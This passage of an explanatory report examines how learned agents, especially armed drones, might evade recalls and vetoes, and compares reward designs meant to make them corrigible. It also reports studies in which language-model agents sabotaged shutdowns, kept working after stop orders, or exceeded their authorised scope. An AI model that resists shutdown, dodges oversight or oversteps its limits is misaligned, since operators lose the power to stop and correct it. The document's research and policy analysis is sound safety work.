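Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) breaks the tie with a bonus. The method lets the agent reject commands without penalty, rewards it as if it had done so, and adds a small constant if it chooses to accept them instead. With a constant of 0.1, a drone that accepts recalls averages a reward of 10.1 and one that rejects them averages 10. The drone receives the constant for choosing to accept, whether or not a recall comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. But it also receives the constant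 on the radar-hiding route, so it still has an incentive to take that route. And no commander would want a live weapon that can reject a recall without penalty. Developers might offer the option only in the simulator and remove it before the weapon enters service, but this suggestion is untested.

Even exact compensation gives people only part of what they want from a weapon they can recall. Researchers call the disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by the responsible humans "corrigibility". *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) sets out four requirements for it, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

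Compensation does not meet the repair requirement. The drone scores 10 whether or not its radio works, so it has no reason to spend fuel climbing to regain a signal. Thornley and colleagues credit Soares and colleagues with the general point that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. A drone trained this way might burn the fuel it needs to fly home, because it receives the compensation when the command arrives rather than when it lands.

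A lost-link default can give the drone the missing reason to stay in contact. If it must return without compensation when it loses contact, it scores 0 out of contact and 10 in contact, so the climb is worth the fuel. This conclusion is inferred from the arithmetic. The default also brings back the military disadvantage of returning, because a jammer still sends the drone home.

### When the agent can influence the decision

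Compensation removes the reward for escaping a recall, but a drone may also influence what its operator decides. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the problem with a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert. It later serves drinks at the bar, where it earns reward for serving people with wristbands. The robot learns to give everybody a wristband because that increases its later reward. A drone that chooses which images its operator sees could similarly learn to show the ones that lead the operator to approve.

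One of their remedies bases the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The concert robot then earns reward for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identity card. Its actual behaviour at the door no longer affects who would have had one, so it goes back to judging ages honestly. The drone's reward would depend on what the operator would have decided after seeing a standard set of images. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this is no use when people want real control, since the agent responds to a hypothetical decision instead of the one somebody made.

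Another remedy rewards the robot only in the 1% of cases where a human checks the customer's card. The robot can't affect who gets checked, so it serves drinks as if every card will be checked. A simulator could do something similar by showing the operator everything on a random sample of missions and scoring only those. If the drone couldn't recognise the sampled missions, it would gain nothing by sending flattering images on the rest. The scarce reward would slow training, and a drone that learned to spot the sampled missions could still cheat on the others.

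### Neutrality about when the mission ends

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, starts from the idea that an agent resists shutdown because it prefers long runs to short ones. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, and to choose at random between runs of different lengths. "Prefers" here means only that the agent reliably chooses one run over the other.

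The running example shows why that could help. Evading raises the drone's average from 8 to 9, but only because it replaces short missions with full-length ones. In full-length missions, a drone that evades scores 9 and one that doesn't scores 10. In missions that end early, a drone that tries to evade and fails scores −1, while one that doesn't try scores 0. Evading is therefore worse at either length. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that, under some further conditions, an agent with such preferences never accepts a loss to make one length more likely than another. Intuitively, someone who is content to decide by a coin toss has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin.

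The training method makes repeating the same length less rewarding. The agent plays a series of runs that look identical to it. In run i, a coin of value v earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is how many lengths are possible, and m is the most that the agent could have collected at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times earns 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing it again, and 1.69 times for switching to the short one. Over ten runs, always choosing the long run earns a total of about 8.0 and tossing a coin about 10.1. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it can't tell the runs apart, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

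Thornley and colleagues first tried this in small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means the agent chooses short and long runs equally often, and usefulness as the share of available coins it collects in a run of the chosen length. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness.

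In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) went on to train neural networks with PPO and A2C and test them in grids the agents had not seen. There, their agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. An updated version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77, well short of 1. The result matters for drones because they are usually trained with PPO, and earlier experiments suggested that algorithms of its kind learn to avoid interruption.

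The same team fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs. Qwen's probability of choosing the long run was 0.995 before training and 0.487 afterwards. The researchers also tested both models on a choice like the drone's, a type of choice absent from the training. One option delayed shutdown and raised the average score but lowered the score at each run length. Qwen's probability of choosing that option was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which that option was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

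How reassuring this is depends on how a weapon chooses its actions. A policy that always took its most probable action would almost never evade, but one that sampled actions according to their probabilities would evade nearly 30% of the time.

A bigger problem for weapons appeared in a control test where delaying shutdown also improved the score at each length. The retrained Qwen favoured delaying, as the theory predicts. A radar-hiding route that happens to block the operator's signal is the same kind of option, so neutrality would not stop a drone from taking it. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even in this test. The researchers count this as overgeneralisation, though in an armed drone it would be the safer mistake.

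Neutrality about length also does little to address vetoes, because a drone that holds fire keeps flying and its mission may last as long as if it had struck. Developers would have to sort missions by whether the operator refused the attack, which nobody in this line of work has tried. If a drone recalled early cannot earn any reward, m is 0 and the formula breaks down, so the designers would have to score something else on short missions, such as getting home intact. The rewards for short and long missions would not need to match exactly. In one test, neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the long run was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the short one.

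Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices performance, because a longer run is often better. In his example, an agent can add three moves to a two-move game by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. Similarly, a drone might be able to make a refuelling detour that loses 1 point but lets it attack three more sites. The detour is worth 29 points overall, but a neutral drone would not make it because the detour lowers the score at any given mission length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues leave testing that claim to future work.

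Thorstad also doubts that resistance to shutdown is likely enough to justify the sacrifice. He argues that an agent that respects human wishes will usually stop when someone asks it to and gives a good reason. Like his objection to instrumental convergence, this argument barely applies to a drone rewarded only for destroying sites.

### Hiding the interruption from the learner

An agent can't learn to avoid an interruption it never experiences. Riedl and Harrison built a button on this principle. Pressing it disconnects the agent from its sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of its surroundings, where it keeps working and earning reward while a human steers the real machine out of danger.

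They tested the idea on a small grid. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked past the button and pressed it 50 times per trial, and each press moved the agent away from its work. The agent could disable the button by walking over to it.

| Set-up | Score | Disables the button? |
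|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, modified button | 9,967 | No |
| Modified button, immediate return of control | 9,758 | No |

The agent finished only 22 points short of the maximum when it walked over to the ordinary button and disabled it. It had nothing to gain from disabling the modified button. The 9,967 points in the modified button's row include virtual points, because the real machine spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back.

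If the agent regained control of the machine at once, it was away from its work and lost reward on the way back, which can teach it to avoid the button. It did not learn this in the original grid, but when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the 1-point loss outside the work cell, it disabled the button every time. Their full method therefore has a frozen copy of the policy bring the machine back to work while the learning agent stays in the virtual world. With that method, the agent did not disable the button in the altered grid either.

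In the running example, a recalled drone would destroy a virtual site and collect its 10 points, so obeying averages 10 points and evading averages 9. The arithmetic is the same as for compensation, but nobody has to estimate how many points the drone lost by being recalled, because the virtual mission determines the number.

The method suits a robot that keeps learning in service, which most weapons would not do. If a weapon's policy is frozen, leaving interruptions out of training, as described earlier, already gives the result in the table's second row. A drone that kept learning would need a virtual battlefield that matched its real sensor data closely enough that it could not detect the switch. A remote pilot or a second controller would have to fly it home, because its learned policy would not. If a wiring fault left the real trigger connected, the drone could fire at real objects while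 its network processed simulated ones. Riedl and Harrison say that they have no proof the method works in all circumstances and that it offers no guarantee against an agent able to inspect and change its own circuits.

### Practising overrides in training

Hiding overrides from a drone means it never learns to cope with a veto, which is a problem if it is supposed to carry on afterwards. Conrad, Panda and colleagues at Cranfield University studied this problem in a simulated civil drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026). The drone flies to a destination among ten moving aircraft with patchy sensor data, and its PPO-trained network has a memory that keeps track of what the drone can't currently see. Occasionally, a supervisor takes over the steering for a second or two.

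The override often went well, but after the ordinary policy regained control, it collided on about 15% of the flights that had no collision when flown identically without an override. This was partly because the supervisor's unfamiliar manoeuvres had disturbed the network's memory. When the researchers copied the disturbed memory into an uninterrupted drone, its collision rate also rose. Wiping the memory after each override made matters worse, because it also erased useful information.

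Their solution includes overrides in the network's training and adds inputs that show when a supervisor has replaced the network's action and what the original action was. The best design cut collisions after an override by 74% and mission failures caused by overrides by 69%, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. In a small trial with one human operator, three such designs reduced those failures from about 65% of flights to between 21% and 25%.

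When the supervisor overrides the network during training, the reward that follows reflects the supervisor's action rather than the one the network proposed. Conrad and colleagues therefore mask overridden steps by setting to zero the difference between the reward that followed and what the critic, PPO's second network, had predicted. The result of the supervisor's action then doesn't count for or against the network's proposal.

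Masking may not remove the reason to avoid overrides, because it covers only the overridden steps. The critic still learns from everything that happened, and actions before the override still get credit or blame for what followed it. The reward has no term for accepting an override. It adds points for progress and arrival, and subtracts them for collisions, near misses, jerky steering, delay and touching the boundary.

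Masking the step at which the attack drone turned back does not change its incentive to evade. Suppose the drone flies straight on half of its training missions and evades on the other half, so that the critic predicts 8.5 points. A straight flight that ends in a strike counts 1.5 points in favour of flying straight, and one that ends in a recall counts 8.5 points against. If one straight flight in five is recalled, the average is 0.5 points against flying straight, and the same calculation gives 0.5 points in favour of evading. Masking changes neither figure. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, it removes the incentive to choose actions that don't trigger the override, but not the incentive to steer away from situations where overrides are common. This follows from the training rule, and Conrad and colleagues did not test for it.

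Their experiment was unlikely to show such avoidance because the training program timed overrides at random, leaving the drone no obvious way to make them rarer. If vetoes depend on the target, however, the drone can learn what triggers them. To remove the incentive to avoid overrides, developers would also have to change the returns, for instance by cutting each interrupted run at the override and filling in the expected value of an uninterrupted mission. That would compensate the drone for the override, so ignoring the command would again score as much as obeying it.

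### Limits in place of points

Points can always be traded against other points, so a designer might prefer to set a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the training program maximises one average while keeping another below a ceiling:

maximise E[mission reward] subject to E[D] ≤ ε

Here D is 1 if the drone disobeyed a recall on that mission and 0 otherwise, and ε is the share of missions on which the designers will tolerate disobedience. Many such methods attach a penalty to D and raise it until the drone stays within the limit. In the running example, the penalty for ignoring a recall would settle at 10 points, where ignoring it no longer increases the drone's total reward. If the designers doubled the reward for a site, the penalty would double automatically, which is an advantage over a penalty that someone has to retune.

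If the ceiling is above zero, however, the best-scoring policy still ignores as many recalls as the ceiling allows. With ε = 0.01, the drone averages 8.1 points by ignoring one recall in twenty. If it can tell which recalls protect the most valuable targets, it will ignore those.

The result also depends on what D counts. If D counts only recalls that the drone received and disobeyed, a drone that avoids contact stays within the limit and averages 9. The limit then has the same loophole as the separate penalties for attacking after a veto. If D counts every strike that the operator would have refused, avoiding contact breaks the limit as often as open disobedience does. But the simulation then has to include what the operator would have decided, and the same requirement makes it difficult to withhold the points.

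A stricter method, shielding, blocks or replaces forbidden actions as the drone tries to take them, however much reward they would earn. But if the shield acts only once a recall is received, the drone still earns 9 points for avoiding contact and 8 for obeying. Carey's robot failed in the same way. It had to obey its shutdown button, but it bypassed the button. Thornley and colleagues want to compare their own method with constrained training, among others, but had not yet run the comparison.

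The table compares the six designs for the drone with one site to attack and a recall on one mission in five.

| Design | Average for obeying | Average for evading at a loss of 1 | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit a for an obeyed recall | 8 + 0.2a | 9 | No single credit suits every mission, and one above 10 rewards provoking recalls |
| Compensation for the lost reward | 10 | 9 | Ignoring the recall also averages 10, and the drone has no reason to keep its link working |
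| Neutrality about mission length | 10 on full missions, 0 on recalled ones | 9 on full missions, −1 on recalled ones | It does not cover vetoes, or evasion that also improves the mission |
| Hidden interruption | 10 | 9 | It needs a convincing virtual world and another controller to fly the drone home |
| Practised overrides with masking | 8 | 9 | The incentive to steer away from overrides remains |
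| Limit of 1% on strikes the operator would refuse | 8.1, using the allowance | Exceeds the limit | The simulator must know what the operator would have decided |

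## What have experiments with language-model agents shown about stopping mid-task?

The reward designs described so far rest on proofs and small simulations. Researchers have run far larger tests of stopping on a different kind of system, the language-model agent, which is a text-generating model that can also run commands, read the results and keep working for hours without anyone approving each step. These are the most capable agents anyone has trained to finish tasks, and researchers can send them a stop command thousands of times and count the outcomes.

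### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test to find out why, in a study titled *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that request anyway and lose the chance to submit. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

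| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last row is a control that kept the original wording but removed the conflict between stopping and finishing, and the resistance disappeared. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the control, and never tried to avoid shutdown under either clarified version, in 500 samples each.

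The 7% looks worse than it is because any action other than an immediate request for the next problem counted as non-compliance, including saving results or looking around before complying. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. By the stricter standard, a drone that sent one last picture before turning for home would have disobeyed its recall. Still, Gemini did try to interfere with the shutdown in some of the warned episodes.

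Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and 89% of those with one, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick and part of the real challenge. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. Much of the resistance after a warning may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that mistakes a real recall for an exercise still disobeys it.

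A perfect score of zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind expects that a modified test could bring the resistance back. Palisade's own clarified wording did not eliminate the resistance, and it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording when Google DeepMind tried both. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant repeated the comparison on o4-mini. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, which already asked it to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

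In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a robot dog controlled by a language model acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

### Confusion or ordinary reasoning?

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the model's resistance to stopping. The user had asked for two incompatible things without ranking them, and the model prioritized the wrong one. The team calls this an accident risk, not evidence that the model was pursuing its own agenda. The model may still have a mild preference for survival, but this test is too noisy to detect it.

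Critics in the comments under the study disagreed. One argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it finishing and had acted on that, which is the instrumental reasoning that theorists predicted. On this view, the explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning. The commenter argued that a designer can prevent one unwanted behaviour with a sentence but cannot list every harmful step that might help with a task, and that the reasoning will get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Another commenter doubted that the warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone taking a quiz with instructions to let their pen be taken would not hide it. The reply was that the test was more like an escape room, where a voice announcing that the key will end the game sounds like part of the game.

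A defender of the study then distinguished resisting shutdown to finish the task just received from having a general drive to keep running whatever the task, and thought the first explained all the data. The critic answered that the first is bad enough, because an agent could decide to resist shutdown anew in every session, with almost any goal. The defender thought the main question was whether people can control the goal, and that the problem looks manageable if one sentence can put a stop command above the task.

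The argument over a survival drive matters little for a weapon, because the drone in the running example evades vetoes without one. The source of the goal matters more. Gemini got its maths task from a message, and another message could take priority over it. One commenter proposed testing a conflict with a goal that developers had instilled by further training, and someone replying for the study expected stronger resistance there. A mission reward also instils a goal through training, so a weapon trained on one is closer to the proposed experiment than to the one the team ran.

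Thorstad thinks the evidence for shutdown resistance is thin. Palisade studied a single task with nothing serious at stake, and its results weakened when other researchers explained to the models how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. He is right that a maths test is weak evidence of what an agent would do when stopping mattered. But without better evidence, buyers of an autonomous weapon can't be confident that it would stop when told to.

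### Orders that do not rank the recall

A mission order with an instruction to destroy a site in one paragraph and an instruction to comply with recalls in another resembles the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time. An order meant for a language model should state that a recall outranks the objective and specify what counts as complying. Gemini sometimes issued no command because it treated silence as the way to accept shutdown, so the clarified instructions told it to carry on and make the next request. A drone's order would similarly have to name the action, such as returning or disarming.

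Where a rule is written also matters. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when it was in the user's instruction, but in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. When the researchers told the models to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. The models had rarely missed the rule, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, it had been shown to the model before the model first used a work tool. Autonomous weapons could similarly disregard rules of engagement placed in an annex.

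*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same team, tested whether supervision helps. Pressure to finish doubled the violation rate across four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the three open models, the rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8%. It stayed at 65.3% when a scripted user told the agent that they trusted it and it should keep going, and fell to 41.7% when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. An operator who is nominally on the loop but approves every action may help about as little as the trusting user did.

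Neither study included a stop command, and both used tasks designed so that an agent couldn't finish without breaking a rule. Their figures therefore measure how strongly pressure to finish competes with such a rule, not the share of recalls an agent would ignore.

### Stop commands sent to 2026 models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. The best evidence on their successors comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Thornley. The researchers took recordings of agents working on 150 software tasks, inserted a stop request at ten points in each, and tested how seven models responded. With six wordings of the request, this made 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the real operator.

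Most agents obeyed requests to stop. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% and 3.6% on two standard sets of tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time on each of the three. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of command-line tasks on which models disobeyed most often. Its last column shows how often a model with no way to check signatures stopped for a fake request that the researchers had planted in a file or query result.

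| Model | Ignored a stop, signature check available | Ignored a stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

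Authentication can make a large difference. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked, and it also stopped for most of the fake requests. The same trade-off between obeying stop requests and rejecting fakes arose earlier with forged recalls, and the signature check reduced it for most models but not for DeepSeek.

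In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the stop request and received confirmation that it was genuine. Some models gave the unfinished task as their reason. Kimi K3, when ordered to stop because its budget was nearly gone, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A drone that reads its orders as text might similarly treat a recall for low fuel as a reason to attack sooner. When the models had no signature check, in 77% of the non-compliant responses the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

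The evidence is mixed on whether agents are most likely to disobey a stop instruction when the task is nearly done, which would make aborts close to a target less reliable. On one set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked around the middle.

An operator who vetoes one attack in five issues 200 vetoes in 1,000 missions. At a non-compliance rate of 0.3%, fewer than one of those vetoes would fail on average, and at 11.7% about 23 would. The software results don't establish the real rate for a weapon. Biyani and colleagues also tested only what a model does after a stop request arrives. An agent that kept the request from being sent would have scored as fully compliant, so the tests don't measure whether agents avoid contact or disable a veto. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested.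 Two other language models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be evaluations, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the score for transcripts of real use.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, distinguishes between noticing a command and obeying it. In the tests, mostly on older models, an order to halt arrived while an agent was checking a server's health. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up. In a further test with six models, a separate program ended the run as soon as the order appeared. This worked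 in 120 of 120 trials, as expected, because the models had no chance to decide. When the decision was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials.

A recall also requires more than a halt, since the agent has to switch to another task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even powerful models still have difficulty handling interruptions during long web tasks.

Developers' own tests show the same tension between finishing a job and respecting its limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at completing complex tasks. More capable models don't always get worse at staying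 within scope. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, does so better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### What does not transfer to a flight-control policy

A small neural network that flies a drone receives numbers for position, speed and the target's location, and perhaps one input that changes from 0 to 1 when a recall arrives. Nobody can add a sentence telling it that the recall comes first, so the jump from 7% to 100% has no equivalent for this kind of network. Its developers would have to change the reward and retrain it, or have a separate system enforce the recall.

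The stated reasons and the suspicion of a test don't apply to a small flight-control policy either, because it produces no written reasoning and has no concept of a test. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about computers and may work out how a shutdown operates the first time it encounters one, whereas a flight-control policy is largely limited to behaviour that training strengthened. This makes unexpected behaviour on its first mission less likely, but it also makes a learned habit of evasion harder to correct in the field.

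The testing method could transfer more easily than the results. Developers could replay simulated missions, insert a recall at many points and count how often the policy turns back. They would also need to let the policy affect whether the recall gets through, which Biyani and colleagues did not let their models do. The findings apply more directly when a language model directs a drone and conventional software flies it, because the wording of the order matters again.

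## What do weapons, rules and tests put between a learned policy and an abort command?

Whether a learned agent could interfere with an abort depends on which part of the weapon it controls. A network that only recognises trucks has far less influence over the radio link than one that chooses the route.

### Where the learning sits

In drones now used in war, the learned part mostly recognises targets and helps with the final approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that AI takes control of many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war during that approach. Developers normally train a recognition network on labelled images. The network gives each possible label a probability, and the training program applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. If the picture shows a truck, the penalty is 0.11 when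 the network is 90% sure of a truck and 0.69 when it is 50% sure. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an attack goes ahead, so a veto can't increase it. Conventional guidance software then usually steers towards whatever the network has marked. A drone like this may still fly on after an abort command, but only because its engineers gave it no way to receive one.

A developer could instead train recognition and steering together and award points for hits. An outsider could not tell which approach the developer used without access to the drone's software or training records.

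Experimental combat aircraft are closer to the running example. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which agents from eight teams fought simulated F-16 duels with guns. The winning agent then beat a human F-16 pilot 5-0. Lockheed Martin, whose agent came second, described training it by reinforcement learning, with rewards its engineers shaped using expert knowledge of air combat. But nobody in those duels could veto an attack, so an agent had nothing to gain by evading a veto.

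DARPA later put learned agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. It flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The agent steered the aircraft but had no access to the pilots' switch, and it couldn't fly out of contact with them because they were on board.

Uncrewed aircraft lack that second protection. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory had an agent fly an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours near Eglin. Colonel Hamilton, whose drone story had drawn worldwide attention two months earlier, said the flight had proved a multi-layer safety framework. The announcement did not explain how developers had scored the agent.

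A language model that directs drones turns an officer's order into tasks, such as searching an area, and conventional software does the flying. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon is using tools such as Anthropic's Claude in its war with Iran, but it doesn't describe Claude controlling drones. Developers reward language models for completing many kinds of task, so a model may favour finishing a job even if it never trained on a military mission. The model can delay or misread abort commands that pass through it as text. Sending aborts straight to each drone prevents this, although the model can still send the drones somewhere with poor reception. Palisade Research's robot dog could resist shutdown because the shutdown ran through software that its language model could change.

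| System | Mission reward in training? | Vetoes in training? | Could the agent affect the abort path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Normally none, since the score is for correct labels | They have no place in the task | Hardly |
| Simulated dogfights, 2020 | Yes | No | The duels had no abort path |
| X-62A | DARPA's announcement does not say | DARPA's announcement does not say | It could not reach the pilots' switch |
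| Language model directing drones | Reward for finishing many kinds of task | Depends on the developer | Yes, if it relays commands or picks routes |

None of the four is known to combine a mission reward, vetoes in training and influence over the abort path. But the evidence is limited, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review for autonomous systems. The best-known stories of drones beyond their operators' control don't provide an example either, because Hamilton withdrew his and people had removed the link from the drones in Ukraine before launch. A real case could still exist but be secret or be mistaken for a lost link.

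### An abort path outside the policy

Engineers can design a weapon so that an abort command never passes through the learned policy. In such a weapon, a receiver sends each command to a small program that checks whether it is genuine. That program sets the permission to attack, which the policy can read but not change. The policy can request a strike, but a separate circuit carries it out only while the permission stands. On a recall, the program disconnects the policy and switches control to a conventional autopilot with a stored route home.

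This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors a learned policy and overrides it when it reaches set limits. Engineers can check a monitor with a few dozen rules, whereas nobody can check every output of a large network in advance.

The US Air Force has used the same idea on F-16s since 2014 to catch mistakes by human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A pilot can override the system, which is reasonable for a person, but giving a learned policy the same ability would undo the separation.

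Some weapons can already be aborted in flight. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munitions, advertises a "wave-off" that lets an operator break off an attack and then commit to the same target or a different one. The operator must send the command early enough for the weapon to turn away. A drone moving at speed v that can accelerate sideways at a needs about v²/a of distance to turn. At 100 kilometres an hour and twice the acceleration of gravity, that is 39 metres. If the command takes a second to arrive and pass its checks, the operator must send it at least 67 metres or so from the target. At 300 kilometres an hour, the distance is about 440 metres. People near the target need a further margin for the blast. An abort that arrives too late fails whatever the policy has learned, so an investigator has to work out this distance before blaming the software.

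The separate path is good at stopping a policy that ignores commands. Suppose a policy ignores one veto in ten and the lock on the trigger fails one time in a thousand. If those failures are unrelated, the weapon attacks after only one in 10,000 of the vetoes it receives.

But the lock, like the shield described earlier, can't act on a veto that never arrives. Suppose hills and jamming normally block 5% of vetoes. If the policy has learned routes that raise the figure to 20% near homes, the lock records no fault, because the blocked commands never reached it. The policy needs no access to the radio for this, because steering the aircraft also changes its reception. Only a default that withdraws permission when the link is lost protects against this.

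In some weapons, only instructions to the crew maintain the separation. Just Security notes that some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. A commander can change doctrine quickly, without any change to the hardware.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar trio before fielding. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against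 sudden attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. The drone in the running example chooses air-defence sites to destroy, so it would need the review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The group also notes that the 2023 version replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change followed the department's style guide.

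The earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive explicitly said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it must not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The policy section of the 2023 directive doesn't repeat that rule. Some of its effect probably survives, because a weapon designed to start choosing targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so loses the exemption for semi-autonomous systems. However, losing the exemption leads to a review rather than the earlier ban.

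Neither the directive's policy section nor its list of responsibilities addresses what a policy learns from its reward. The anti-tamper rules guard against "unauthorised parties", a term that doesn't fit the weapon's own software well. Developers must seek a new review if they substantially change a weapon's algorithms. A developer who doubled the reward for a destroyed site but kept the same network and training program might argue that the algorithm hadn't changed, even though the retrained weapon could respond to vetoes quite differently. That reading is conjecture, and reviewers might well reject it.

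On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force, and no reliable report of a new one has appeared. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would write the human-judgment requirement and some of the testing rules into law, making them harder to drop in a later directive.

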